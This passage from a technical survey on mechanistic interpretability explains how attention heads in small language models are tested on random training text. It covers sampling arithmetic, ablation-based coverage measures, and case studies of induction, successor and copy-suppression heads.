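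Both mistaken labels came from the OV circuit alone. The attention tests ruled them out, but the evidence for induction is also narrow because it comes from one tiny model and a few hand-written prompts. On one prompt with a repeat, the head attended to the wrong character. The head was also not ablated, so the evidence shows how it behaves but not what function it serves in the model.

### How much text to sample

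Sampling ordinary text avoids the problems of templates and single sources, but a small sample can miss rare behaviours. If a behaviour occurs at a fraction $p$ of tokens, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen tokens include no example of it is $(1-p)^n$. For a behaviour that occurs at 1 token in 2,000, this gives:

| Tokens sampled | Chance of missing the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.78 |
| 2,000 | 0.37 |
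| 6,000 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 |

A 95% chance of seeing at least one example takes about $3/p$ tokens. But one example is rarely enough to recognise a pattern. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted a pattern only if they found it in at least three sentences. A sample of 10,000 tokens would contain five examples on average, but would still have a 12% chance of containing fewer than three.

The formula also assumes that the tokens are independent, which they aren't if they come from the same few documents. Suppose the behaviour occurs only on a certain kind of code, which appears in one document in 100, and occurs 50 times in each of those documents. If every document is 1,000 tokens long, the overall rate is still 1 token in 2,000. But a sample of ten whole documents, or 10,000 tokens, would miss the behaviour about 90% of the time. A sample of one token from each of 10,000 documents, along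 with the text before it, would miss it less than 1% of the time.

### Why the strongest examples can mislead

A head does little at most positions, so reading random examples is slow. Researchers often save time by reading only the examples where a component is most active or has the largest effect. This works badly if some functions have smaller effects than others.

Suppose that in the invented head, A worsens predictions by 5 units at each of 10 tokens, B by 1 unit at each of 30, and C by half a unit at each of 40. The totals are still 50, 30 and 20 units. The ten strongest examples all show A, and none of the top 40 show C, even though C affects more tokens than A or B.

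Studies of image models have found this problem in practice. The neuron descriptions in *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) fitted the top 0.1% of images well, but the top 1% and 5% began to include quite different things, only slightly related to the descriptions. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024), the strongest examples failed to reveal a known bias in the model, while examples from the middle of the activation range revealed it.

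*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) tested a description of head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small. The description accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect across ordinary text and 88.1% on the 1% of text where the head mattered most. Testing only on that 1% would have made the description look slightly better than it was.

A head's strongest examples can also leave out a function that a narrow test has correctly identified. Luger and colleagues examined a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier work had linked to multiple-choice questions, and found no such questions among its strongest examples. They point out that these questions make up a small share of ordinary text.

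### Steps of a full-distribution check

A full-distribution check tests a hypothesis about a head on a random sample of text like the model's training data. Researchers differ in the details, but a thorough check would go roughly as follows:

1. Sample text from many documents and sources, in about the proportions the model saw in training.
2. Ablate the head and record how much the model's predictions change at each position.
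3. Read examples with strong, middling and weak effects, as well as some chosen at random.
4. Write down what the head does, precisely enough that an example could fail to fit.
5. Measure how much of the head's total effect the description covers.
6. Study what is left over, and ablate the head separately on text that shows each further behaviour.

For the fourth step, McDougall and colleagues set three conditions on what the model was already predicting, where the head attended and which logits it lowered. They sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head helped most, and 80% of the sampled cases met all three conditions. That figure doesn't measure coverage, because it is a share of examples rather than of the head's effect, and it leaves out the other 95% of predictions, which accounted for half of the head's benefit to the model.

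To measure coverage, they compared two ablations. One removed the head's direct effect on the logits entirely, and the other removed everything except the behaviour they had described. If $D_{\text{all}}$ and $D_{\text{rest}}$ are the average changes in the model's predicted probabilities under the two ablations, then

$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{rest}}}{D_{\text{all}}}$$

For the invented head, keeping only A would leave a change of 50 units out of 100, so the share explained would be 50%, no matter how well the head did on the 200 prompts. McDougall and colleagues used this formula to calculate their figure of 76.9%.

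Describing a head's function may be the hardest step. Luger and colleagues suspect that their multiple-choice head has a single, more general function, but they have not been able to describe it precisely enough to test the description on every example.

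## Head 1.4 of a four-layer code model: induction, indentation and previous tokens

Researchers studied head 1.4 of attn-only-4l, a small language model with four attention layers and no MLP layers, first on one kind of prompt and then on a random sample of the model's training text. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Nanda describes training the model on 22 billion tokens, 80% from web text and 20% from Python code. Attention-only models predict text too poorly for practical use, but they are easier to analyze because only attention heads add to the residual stream.

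### Completing a docstring

In 2023, Heimersheim and Janiak examined how this model completes docstrings, which are comments that describe a Python function and its arguments. A simplified prompt looks like this:

```
def report(self, load, size, files, last):
    """make a report

    :param load: old text
    :param size: big box
    :param
```

The next word should be "files", because docstrings list the arguments in order. On prompts like this, with random words as names, the model predicted the right word about 75% of the time.

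The model could have done this by counting lines, so the researchers added extra names to the definition to make counting fail. The model then chose the right name 56% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing.

To trace how it did this, they ran the model on pairs of prompts with different argument names. They then replaced one head's output at one position with its output from the other prompt. If the model got worse at choosing the right name, the head had been supplying information about the names at that position. In the example above, the main steps would be:

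1. At the comma after "size" in the definition, head 1.4 attends to "size" and writes information about it.
2. At "files" in the definition, head 2.0 attends to that comma, so the position of "files" now holds the information that "size" came just before.
3. At the last "param", head 1.4 attends to "size" in the docstring, which followed the previous "param".
4. Also at the last "param", heads 3.0 and 3.6 use the information about "size" to find "files" in the definition, and copy it.

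Head 1.4 therefore contributes twice to the same prediction, as an induction head at the last "param" and as a loose previous-token head at the comma. In the second role, it spreads its attention over the last few tokens and sometimes the current one.

The researchers could see both roles only because they tested each position separately. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) studied the same task with an automated method that removes connections between components one at a time, keeping only those that matter to the predictions. It cut the model's 1,377 connections to 34 and correctly kept head 1.4. But it grouped the head's outputs at all positions together, so the result could not reveal that the head had two functions. The paper explains that this choice saved computing time and that the method can handle positions separately, as it did for another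 task.

### How context changes the behaviour

Heimersheim and Janiak next tried to find out what makes head 1.4 switch. They wrote very short prompts in which a token was followed by three random words and then the same token again. From the repeated token, a pure induction head would attend to the first of the three words, and a pure previous-token head would attend to the third.

When the repeated token was "param", the head attended most to the first word. When it was a comma, the head attended mostly to the comma itself and the few tokens before it. When it was an ordinary word such as "lemon", the head attended mostly to the marker that opens every text. These results suggest a simple rule in which the destination token determines the head's behaviour.

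That rule failed when the researchers replaced the third word with an equals sign, because the head then performed induction at the comma too. They suspect this helps with default values, as in "size=None, files=", where the token just before the comma is the default rather than the argument's name.

These findings also fit head 1.4 having only one function, which is to attend to the latest argument name. In a plain list of arguments, that name comes just before the comma. If the argument has a default value, the name is further back from the comma, and in a docstring it follows the previous "param". The docstring prompts can't rule this out because they are all about arguments.

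### Sorting five million rows of attention

Later in 2023, Janiak, Mathwin and Heimersheim checked the head on a much wider range of text. They drew 5,000 prompts at random from the model's training data, which gave about 5 million rows of attention. Each row contains the head's attention weights from one destination token to all the available source tokens.

They sorted the rows automatically into four categories:

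- **Previous:** attention to a few of the preceding tokens.
- **Inactive:** attention to the markers at the beginning and end of a text.
- **Previous and induction:** a mixture of the two.
- **Unknown:** everything else.

A row was classified as one of the first three behaviours only if that behaviour accounted for at least 95% of its attention. Under this strict rule, a row with 90% of its attention on the preceding tokens and 10% on something unrelated would count as unknown, as would a row showing any behaviour the researchers had not defined.

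"Previous" was the most common category overall, followed by "inactive" and "unknown". The destination token did not determine the head's behaviour, which confirmed on ordinary text what the results for commas had suggested.

The classification worked worst on indentation. Indentation in Python shows which block of code a line belongs to, and the model has single tokens for a new line followed by a certain number of spaces. At the tokens for three and seven spaces, about 87% of rows were unknown. The researchers read examples and found that the head very often attended from the start of an indented line to the start of an earlier line with a bigger indentation. They believe this pattern accounts for most of the unknown rows at these two tokens, but they did not count the cases.

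Some other examples were less clear. At the word "width", the head seemed to attend to recent arithmetic symbols, though the researchers saw few cases of this. At "dict" in "collections.defaultdict", it attended more to "collections" than to the two tokens in between. This row counted as "previous", but a preference for nearby tokens can't explain why the furthest of the three got the most attention. The head may therefore have more specific behaviours even in the rows that were classified.

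The sample was large enough to include fairly rare behaviours, but the list of categories was short, so a rare behaviour could be in the sample and still go unnoticed among the unknown rows.

A more recent method doesn't require researchers to define the categories first. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o examples of a head's attention on several sentences and asked them to write a program that approximates the attention pattern. The programs still described some heads of Llama-3.2-3B poorly. A program for head 1.4 would need several branches, and the examples would have to include text to which each branch applies.

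### Redirecting the head to the first token

The 5 million rows show where head 1.4 attends, but not whether this affects the model's predictions. To test that, Janiak, Mathwin and Heimersheim chose three behaviours and wrote a template for each, imitating code from the training data. They then forced the head to give all its attention at one position to the first token of the text, and measured how well the model predicted the next token. If $i$ is the chosen position, the head's output there becomes

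$$h_i = W_O W_V\, x_1$$

The text always opens with the same marker, and later tokens can't affect it, so $x_1$ and the head's output are always the same. The researchers were in effect replacing the output with a constant.

This constant is a sensible neutral value because head 1.4 produces almost exactly the same output whenever its attention rests on the opening marker. Later layers have therefore received it often during training, so it is less likely to disrupt them than an output the head does not normally produce.

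Theory also supports treating this kind of resting as an "off" state. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) considers a task in which an attention layer must write the average of the earlier tokens when it reaches a trigger, and nothing at any other position. The paper proves that a single softmax layer can do this almost perfectly only if it puts nearly all its attention on the first token wherever there is no trigger. If the softmax is replaced by a formula that lets every weight be zero, the layer can do the task without resting anywhere.

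Evidence from a real model is consistent with this. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied the heads a model uses for addition problems whose answers are all one too high. Many of these heads attended to the first token, mostly at positions that did not matter for the task. Neither result shows that head 1.4 writes nothing when it rests. If a later head uses the resting output as a sign that, for example, nothing has been repeated, redirecting the attention would still give that head false information.

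The effects were large for all three behaviours:

| Behaviour | Prompts | Top prediction correct: normal | Top prediction correct: redirected | Mean probability of correct token: normal | Mean probability of correct token: redirected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% | 25% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Bigger indentation | 50 | 100% | 4% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Previous token | 50 | 100% | 80% | 0.87 | 0.40 |

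The previous-token behaviour looks much less important than the others if we count only top predictions, but it had the largest fall in probability. A token with a probability of 0.87 can lose more than half of it and still be the top prediction. In the induction prompts, the correct token usually led by only a small margin, so a much smaller fall was enough to put another token first. We therefore can't tell from these figures which behaviour matters most.

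As a control, the researchers redirected the head at each of the other positions in the prompts, one at a time. In the induction prompts, this never lowered the probability of the correct token by more than 5 percentage points, compared with about 20 at the position where the head performed induction. In the other two sets of prompts, the effect at other positions was negligible. So the damage came from stopping a particular behaviour at the position where it was useful, not from interfering with the head in general.

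### One function or several?

The indentation result is the best evidence that head 1.4 is polysemantic. The description "attends to the latest argument name" might cover both of the head's roles in docstrings, but not its attention from one indented line to another, because there is no name at the source. A description broad enough to cover both the docstring roles and the indentation behavior would rule out almost nothing. Redirecting the head at an indentation position nearly always made the model's top prediction wrong.

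It is less clear that the head has exactly three functions. Induction and previous-token attention may sometimes serve the same purpose, as they seem to in docstrings, and the unknown rows may include other functions. *Gated Attention Blocks*, a later post about separating the functions of attention heads, cites head 1.4 as an example of polysemanticity.

The ablation experiment is a narrow test because it used only three templates, all of which imitate code, although 80% of the training data was web text. The researchers designed each template to bring out a behaviour they had already found. The head could be attending to previous tokens throughout ordinary prose with little effect on predictions. The classification covers the whole range of training text but measures only attention, while the ablations measure effects on only a few kinds of code, so neither shows what share of the head's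 total effect comes from each behaviour. Redirecting the head at positions throughout the 5,000 random prompts would have given a better estimate and could have shown whether the unknown rows matter.

### What is known about the mechanism

Janiak, Mathwin and Heimersheim suspect that one head serves several purposes because this saves parameters, but they made no meaningful progress on explaining how the weights produce the different behaviours. The docstring analysis had explained one part of the induction behaviour. Both "load" and "size" follow an earlier "param" in the docstring, so simple induction would give them equal attention, but head 1.4 attends more to "size", the more recent one.

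Head 1.4's preference came from head 0.4, which attends less to the opening marker at later positions in the text. Its output therefore gives later heads a rough measure of position. When Heimersheim and Janiak swapped head 0.4's attention patterns at the two words, head 1.4 preferred "load" instead. When they swapped only the position information in the model's initial encodings of the two words, head 1.4 attended to them much as before.

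This explains how head 1.4 selects between two induction targets, but not why it performs induction at "param" and usually attends to nearby tokens at a comma. A full explanation would identify the features that head 1.4 matches in each case and the earlier heads that supply them.

One common way to look for such connections is to calculate a composition score, which measures how closely one head's output weights line up with another's input weights. If $O$ is the first head's output matrix and $I$ is the second head's input matrix, the score is

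$$\frac{\lVert OI \rVert}{\lVert O \rVert\, \lVert I \rVert}$$

where the bars denote the overall size of a matrix. Nanda expects the score to work poorly for heads that do many things in different contexts and rely on a given connection only some of the time. The score uses the whole of both matrices, so a connection that head 1.4 needs only at commas could have little influence on it.

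## Pythia-1.4B's successor head, which also completes acronyms

The work on head 1.4 examined the head's attention on ordinary text, but tested its effect on predictions only with templates. Gould and colleagues measured how head 12.0 of Pythia-1.4B affects predictions across a random sample of text. The head had already been labelled a "successor head" based on its weights alone.

### Finding successor heads in the weights

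The idea of a successor head began with a narrow test in *mechanistically interpreting time in gpt 2 small*. Gould, Ho and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small seven prompts, one for each day of the week, such as "If today is Monday, tomorrow is". Head 9.1 was the only head that promoted the right day above the other six every time, though its strongest outputs also included some seemingly irrelevant tokens. It attended mostly to the first token and gave the day only 21% of its attention on average. When the researchers forced all its attention onto the day, the model's predictions improved. They got similar results with months and numbers.

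*Successor Heads* turned this finding into a test that works on any head without running any prompts. It uses eight ordered series: numerals, number words, words such as "first" and "second", days, months, the abbreviations of days and months, and letters. For each head, Gould and colleagues calculated a matrix

$$M = W_U\, W_O W_V\, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

From right to left, $W_E$ gives every token its starting vector, $\mathrm{MLP}_0$ is the model's first MLP layer, $W_O W_V$ is the head's OV circuit, and $W_U$ converts the result into logits. Each entry of $M$ estimates how much the head would raise the logit of one token by attending fully to another. The formula includes $\mathrm{MLP}_0$ because that layer sharply changes a token's representation.

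A head's successor score is the share of tokens in the eight series whose successor gets the highest logit in its series. Successor heads are those that score above one half. The researchers found them in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

The score doesn't measure any other function the head may have. The eight series contain a few hundred tokens, while Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000, so the test uses fewer than one in 1,000 of the entries in $M$. Even a perfect score wouldn't show what the head writes when it attends to "Research" or "Council".

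Ameisen and Batson (2024), in *Investigating successor heads*, repeated the test on an 18-layer model with a slightly stricter rule, under which the successor had to score higher than every other item in all the series. The best head passed for about 80% of tokens and the second best for about 60%. A high-scoring head could still contribute nothing to succession, so they also ablated each head while the model read sequences such as "1 2 3 4 5". The three heads with the highest scores ranked first, third and fifth in importance. This is evidence that the label is reliable on lists, but they left open whether the heads also increment years or help with ordinary prose.

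A test based on weights can cover more than one function. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) scored heads on 20 relations between tokens, such as a year and the following year, or a word and its first letter. In most of the models, a head counted as implementing a relation if the right target was among its ten highest outputs for at least 15% of the pairs. Earlier work had labeled heads in two GPT-2 models with functions such as copying names or supplying capital cities. Every one of those heads had additional functions by this measure.

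Elhelo and Geva also removed the heads that scored highest on a relation and tested the model on that relation. In Pythia 12B, accuracy on the following year fell from 92% to zero, while removing random heads left it at 87%. Accuracy on first letters fell from 91% to 34%. Performance on other relations suffered much less, but Elhelo and Geva had chosen comparison relations that shared fewer than 15% of the target relation's heads. This choice makes sense for checking that the heads matter to the target relation, but it excludes the cases where two functions share the most heads.

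### How successor heads increment

Gould and colleagues found that models represent a token from an ordered series roughly as the sum of two parts. For "March", one part indicates that it is third and the other that it is a month. The position part includes what the researchers call mod-10 features, which are shared by numbers with the same last digit, such as "7", "17" and "27".

These features make incrementing easier because a head doesn't need a separate rule for every number. It can turn "ends in 7" into "ends in 8" and leave most of the rest of the representation unchanged. Gould and colleagues changed what successor heads promoted by adding and subtracting these features. For example, replacing "ends in 3" with "ends in 6" in the representation of "13" should make a head promote "17" instead of "14".

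Ameisen and Batson found a similar division by looking for patterns that recur across all the heads in their model. One pattern was succession that only partly preserved the type of series, so "1" made "2", "two" and "second" more likely. Other patterns preserved the type of series but not the position in it.

Successor heads also tend to favour items that come later in the series over earlier ones, even when neither is the successor. The last digit can't explain this bias, because it is the same for 8 and 28, so the heads must also use some information about size.

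### Measuring the head on ordinary text

To see what head 12.0 does outside these series, Gould and colleagues took 128 random contexts of 512 tokens each from the Pile, which is also Pythia's training data. This gave them about 65,000 predictions. They measured the head's contribution to each one by direct-effect mean ablation, which works as follows:

1. Run the model normally and record the head's output, $h$, and the final residual stream, $r$.
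2. Subtract $h$ from $r$ and add the head's average output, $\bar h$, in its place.
3. Convert the result into probabilities, leaving the outputs of all other components unchanged.
4. Compare the loss before and after. The loss, $L$, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token.

The head's contribution is then

$$\Delta = L(r - h + \bar h) - L(r)$$

Suppose the model normally gives "15" a probability of 0.6 after "14- and", but only 0.3 when the head's output is replaced with its average. The loss rises from 0.51 to 1.20, so the head had reduced it by 0.69.

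The ablation is "direct" because later layers never receive the altered output, so it can't disrupt them and other heads can't compensate for the loss. However, the method misses anything the head contributes through later layers. Head 12.0 is halfway through a 24-layer model, so 11 more layers can use its output. Ameisen and Batson point out that a successor head's indirect effects could be much larger than its direct ones and unrelated to succession.

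Gould and colleagues looked at two sets of predictions. In "winning" cases, ablating head 12.0 raised the loss more than ablating any other head in the model. In "loss-reducing" cases, the head lowered the loss, even if only slightly. Winning cases are easier to interpret, but they over-represent functions that few other heads share. If ten heads help to copy a name, head 12.0 could contribute every time and rarely win. The loss-reducing cases give a better estimate of coverage because they include small contributions.

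The sample is large enough to include most common behaviours, but it could still miss one that occurs in only one document in 100. If all 128 contexts come from different documents, the chance of missing it is $0.99^{128}$, or about 28%.

### Four categories and a remainder

The researchers sorted the cases by comparing the correct next token with the tokens the head attended to most. The first two examples below come from the sample, and the other two illustrate the rules.

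| Category | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Succession | The next token is the successor of one of the five most-attended tokens | "14- and", then "15" |
| Acronym | The next token is an acronym, and its last letter is the first letter of the most-attended token | "Medical Research Council Technology (", then "MR" |
| Copying | The next token is one of the five most-attended tokens | The head attends to "Oxford", and "Oxford" comes next |
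| Greater-than | The case is not succession, but the next token comes later in a series than one of the five most-attended tokens | The head attends to "first", and "third" comes next |

For "MR" to count as an acronym, the head must attend most to "Research", since the token ends in R.

The name "successor head" describes the largest category, but succession accounted for only 38.2% of the total reduction in loss that came directly from the head. Acronyms, copying and greater-than together accounted for 33.1%, and the remaining 28.7% came from cases that fitted none of the four rules.

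The four rules depend on where the head attended and which token was correct, but not on which logits the head raised. A case could therefore count as copying even if the head helped by lowering the logits of other candidates.

The greater-than rule is especially easy to satisfy by chance. Suppose the head attends to five different numbers and the next token is a sixth, unrelated number. The sixth number will be larger than at least one of the others unless it is the smallest of the six, so the rule has a five-in-six chance of being satisfied. The acronym rule is much harder to satisfy by chance because it depends on a particular letter of a single token.

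### Are succession and greater-than separate functions?

Succession and greater-than are probably one function. A head's output depends on the token it attends to, not on the token that comes next in the text. If head 12.0 attends to "first", it could write the same vector in two passages, one that continues with "second" and one that continues with "third". The rules would classify the former as succession and the latter as greater-than, even though the head did the same thing in both.

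The weights of other successor heads also support this reading. In the best head that Ameisen and Batson found, "1" promoted "2" most, but it also promoted "3" and "4", and items almost always suppressed the ones before them in the series. The description "promotes later items in the same series, especially the next one" fits all of this, and it is narrow enough to rule out many other behaviours, such as promoting earlier items or copying.

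Some contrary evidence comes from how models compare years. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed Pythia models through training and tested them on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any number above 32 is a valid ending. Successor heads contributed to this task and appeared at about the time the models learned it. Later in training, the heads' successor behaviour weakened, but the models remained just as good at choosing valid years.

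We might expect succession and greater-than to decline together if they were always the same function, but the fact that they didn't doesn't necessarily mean that a single successor head performs two separate functions. Tigges and colleagues suggest that fewer heads could be performing succession while each has more influence on the prediction. Other components could also have taken over the comparison.

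The heads that *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* selected for succession and for comparing years also overlap only partly. In Pythia 1B, heads 7.0 and 8.5 were among the five selected for each task. In OLMo 1B, another open model, the two lists had no heads in common. Ablating the five year-comparison heads in Pythia 1B reduced accuracy on that task by 69 percentage points, while ablating random heads from the same layers did nothing. However, both lists were based on attention patterns, so they can't show whether a head writes the same thing in both tasks.

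The strongest reason to treat succession and the bias towards larger numbers as separate functions is that they may have different mechanisms. Mod-10 features can explain why "17" leads to a number ending in 8, but they can't explain the bias, so two parts of the OV circuit may be involved. If researchers could remove one part without affecting the other, it would be reasonable to say there are two mechanisms. Even then, it seems better to count them as one function, because both parts would help the model continue an ordered series.

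### What the remaining 28.7% might contain

Some of the "other" category is probably succession or acronym completion that the rules missed. The eight series don't include Roman numerals, so turning "III" into "IV" would not count as succession. A case would also be missed if the relevant number was only the sixth most-attended token. The acronym rule would fail if the head promoted "MR" while attending slightly more to "Medical" than to "Research", because "MR" doesn't end in M.

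It might also include functions that nobody has described. Elhelo and Geva asked GPT-4o to look for patterns in what heads write for the tokens they transform most strongly. One pattern it found in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B extends periods of time, turning "day" into "month" and "month" into "year". This resembles succession but would not fit any of the four rules. There is no evidence that head 12.0 does this.

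A third possibility is that much of the category is noise. Replacing a head's output with its average slightly changes the probability of every token, even where the head does nothing useful. Suppose this raises the loss by 0.001 at 30,000 such positions and lowers it by 0.001 at another 30,000. The positions where the head appears to have helped would add up to 30 units of reduced loss, while 100 real cases of succession worth 0.5 units each would add up to only 50.

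In this example, the noise would make up more than a third of the reduced loss. It doesn't cancel out because the analysis leaves out the positions where the head increased the loss. Comparing the unexplained reductions with the unexplained increases would help to show whether "other" is mostly noise. It probably is if the increases are about as large and as numerous as the reductions. A small number of large reductions would be more likely to contain a real function.

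Copying may also be less distinct than it looks. Ameisen and Batson found that both of their best successor heads partly promoted the whole category a token belonged to. A head that promotes all the months when it attends to "March" will also promote "March" a little. This could explain some copying of ordered tokens, but not the copying of names or ordinary words.

### Acronyms and succession in one head

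The case for calling head 12.0 polysemantic therefore rests mainly on acronyms. One rule can't easily cover both acronyms and succession. A head gets a higher successor score for turning the letter "R" into "S", but to help with "MR" it must turn a word beginning with R into a token that contains R. A rule broad enough to cover both, such as "promotes a token related to the one it attends to", would also cover translation, synonyms and capital cities. The ablation also shows that the head's output made the correct token more likely in the acronym cases, so the evidence goes beyond its attention pattern.

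Gould and colleagues note that succession and acronym completion can both apply in the same context, so the head's functions are not neatly divided by type of text. For example, a report might number its sections and also introduce an organisation's initials in brackets. The head would have to increment at one position and abbreviate a few words later, so we could not predict its function from a label for the whole document, such as "list" or "prose".

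The two functions can often appear in the same passage and still rarely be needed for the same prediction. After "14- and", a number is useful and an acronym isn't. The reverse is usually true after an organisation's name and an opening bracket.

The two functions do not have to share a head. *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) found that eight heads in GPT-2 Small were enough to complete three-letter acronyms, with the outputs of all other components replaced by their averages. The model's successor head, 9.1, was not one of the eight. The four most important heads attended to the initial of the next word and copied it.

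However, the GPT-2 experiment used a different task from the one in Pythia. Its prompts contained invented names, such as "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (", made of words whose capital letter was already a separate token, so the model could find a "W" in the text and copy it. Pythia's head 12.0 helps to predict "MR", a token that doesn't appear in "Medical Research Council Technology". GPT-2's head 9.1 might still help with acronyms of that kind, which the experiment didn't test.

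The pairing in head 12.0 could also be an accident of training. Tigges and colleagues found that in Pythia-160M, head 5.9 was the main successor head for most of training but lost the behaviour towards the end, as head 11.0 gained it. If succession can move between heads so late, the other functions found in the same head may depend on when training stopped. Measuring head 12.0's effect on acronyms and ordered series at several points in training would show whether the two functions developed together or one after the other.

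## GPT-2 Small's head 10.7: several narrow labels, one main function

The label "successor head" left out several functions of Pythia's head 12.0. With head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small, narrow tests instead made one main function look like several. Researchers studying different tasks gave heads of this kind different labels, but one rule accounts for most of what head 10.7 does on ordinary text.

### Labels from two narrow tasks

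One label, "negative name mover", came from studying sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right answer is "John". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explained how GPT-2 Small completes them using 26 attention heads in seven classes. Heads called name movers attend to "John" and raise its logit. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to "John" but lower its logit, which is why they are called negative name movers. They make the model less confident in the right answer, but not enough to change its prediction.

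The other label came from research on repeated sequences. Olsson and colleagues found heads that do the reverse of induction. After "A B ... A", these heads attend to B and make it less likely to be predicted next. Later researchers called them anti-induction heads.

In both tasks, the heads work against the correct answer. McDougall and colleagues argue that both labels describe a single function, which they call copy suppression. Without that explanation, someone who tested head 10.7 on both tasks might have concluded that it was polysemantic, with one function for names and another for repeated sequences.

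### Copy suppression in three steps

Take the text "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war". Copy suppression works as follows:

1. Earlier parts of the model predict "love", copying it from a few words back.
2. At "and", head 10.7 attends to "love", because the residual stream there already contains a prediction of "love".
3. The head lowers the logit for "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

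Without head 10.7, the model continues with "love" again. In an example from web text, the head makes the model less likely to predict "cocaine" after "successfully stopped cocaine and", where the next word is "alcohol".

This rule explains the behaviour in both narrow tasks. In the sentence about Mary and John, the name movers predict "John", which has already appeared, so head 10.7 lowers that prediction. In a repeated sequence, the induction heads predict B, which has also appeared, and head 10.7 lowers that prediction too. The head looks harmful because both tasks use text where copying gives the right answer. In ordinary text the model copies too readily, and the head's corrections help on average. Removing the head's direct effect on the logits raised the average loss by about 0.01 on OpenWebText, an open recreation of GPT-2's training data. The removal also changed the model from slightly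 overconfident to slightly underconfident.

McDougall and colleagues also scored heads from several families of models on both tasks. Among heads with positive scores on both, the two scores were strongly correlated, and head 10.7 ranked first on each. However, this comparison leaves out heads that perform only one of the tasks, so the correlation is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Evidence from the weights

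Copy suppression fitted 80% of the sampled cases in the full-distribution checks described earlier. McDougall and colleagues examined the OV and QK circuits separately to find out whether the weights implement this rule more generally.

They tested the OV circuit with the same kind of matrix as in the successor test, which estimates how attending to one token changes the logit of every token in GPT-2's vocabulary. For 84.70% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose logits fell most. This is much broader evidence than a successor score, because it covers about 50,000 tokens instead of a few hundred. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of", "the" and "that". Seeing "the" once gives little reason to expect it next, so there may be little copying of these words to suppress.

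The result also held fairly well on real text. When the head gave a source token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78.24% of the time.

They tested whether the QK circuit makes the head attend to the token that the model is predicting. For each token in the vocabulary, they gave the head an artificial query containing only the direction that raises that token's logit, and compared this query with the keys for all tokens. For 95.72% of tokens, the best match was the token's own key.

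In the example, the head attends to "love" because the model is predicting "love" at "and". GPT-2 uses one matrix both to encode the tokens it reads and to score the tokens it predicts, so the head might only be attending to earlier copies of the current token. To rule this out, the researchers built the query from the encoding of a current token instead, and the match was much weaker.

These artificial inputs are simpler than the ones the head receives in practice. When McDougall and colleagues reduced the head's real keys to the simplified version, its attention to important tokens typically fell by 0.09, from an average of 0.21. This account therefore leaves out some of what guides the head's attention.

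### Measuring how much the rule explains

To measure coverage, the researchers removed everything the head does except copy suppression. This involved two restrictions:

- **OV restriction:** from each source token, keep only the part of the head's output that lowers that same token's logit.
- **QK restriction:** keep the output only from the 5% of source tokens that the model was already predicting most strongly, and replace the rest with averages.

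In "All's fair in love and", the head can still lower "love" after attending to "love", but it can do almost nothing else.

They compared predictions using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If $P$ contains the model's normal probabilities and $Q$ contains those after an ablation, then

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

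where the sum covers every possible next token $t$. The divergence is zero only if the two sets are identical, and changes to tokens that the model considered likely count for most. The effect explained follows from the earlier formula for the share explained: one minus the ratio of the average divergence with only copy suppression kept to the average divergence with the head's direct effect removed.

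Suppose, for example, that the model gives these probabilities after "All's fair in love and":

| Next token | Normal | Head removed | Only copy suppression kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| "war" | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| "love" | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.175 |
| Anything else | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.275 |

Removing the head produces a divergence of 0.226 nats from the normal predictions, while limiting it to copy suppression produces a divergence of 0.022 nats. Copy suppression therefore explains about 90% of the head's effect at this position.

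Now suppose the head does something else at another position, where the divergences are 0.050 and 0.040. Copy suppression explains only 20% there. The averages over both positions are 0.138 and 0.031, which gives an overall score of about 77%, whereas averaging 90% and 20% would give 55%. The measure gives more weight to positions where the head has a large effect, so another function could have many small effects and barely lower the score.

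The actual results were:

| Test | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| OV restriction only | 81.1% |
| QK restriction only | 95.2% |
| Both restrictions | 76.9% |
| Both, on the 1% of predictions where removing the head changed most | 88.1% |

Applied alone, the OV restriction removes 18.9% of the effect and the QK restriction removes 4.8%. The sum, 23.7%, is close to the 23.1% lost when both apply, so most of the loss comes from limiting what the head writes.

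Other ways of scoring the same ablation give different results. Copy suppression accounts for 82% of the head's average effect on the loss, but only 45% if increases and decreases in loss both count as positive. Like many heads in the last three layers, this head makes predictions worse almost as often as it makes them better, and copy suppression describes its average benefit better than its effects on individual predictions.

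McDougall and colleagues also applied the restrictions to other heads in the last three layers, where copy suppression should explain much less. Head 10.7 had the highest score, but many others scored above 50%. So a score of 50% is weak evidence that a head suppresses copies, and head 10.7's 76.9% is less impressive than it would be if unrelated heads scored close to zero.

### Causal scrubbing of induction heads

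A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a head has another function. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* shows why, with a method that also turns a description of a mechanism into an ablation. Any such description implies that some activity inside the model doesn't matter. Researchers replace that activity with the model's activity on other, randomly chosen text. If the description is right, the model should perform as well as before.

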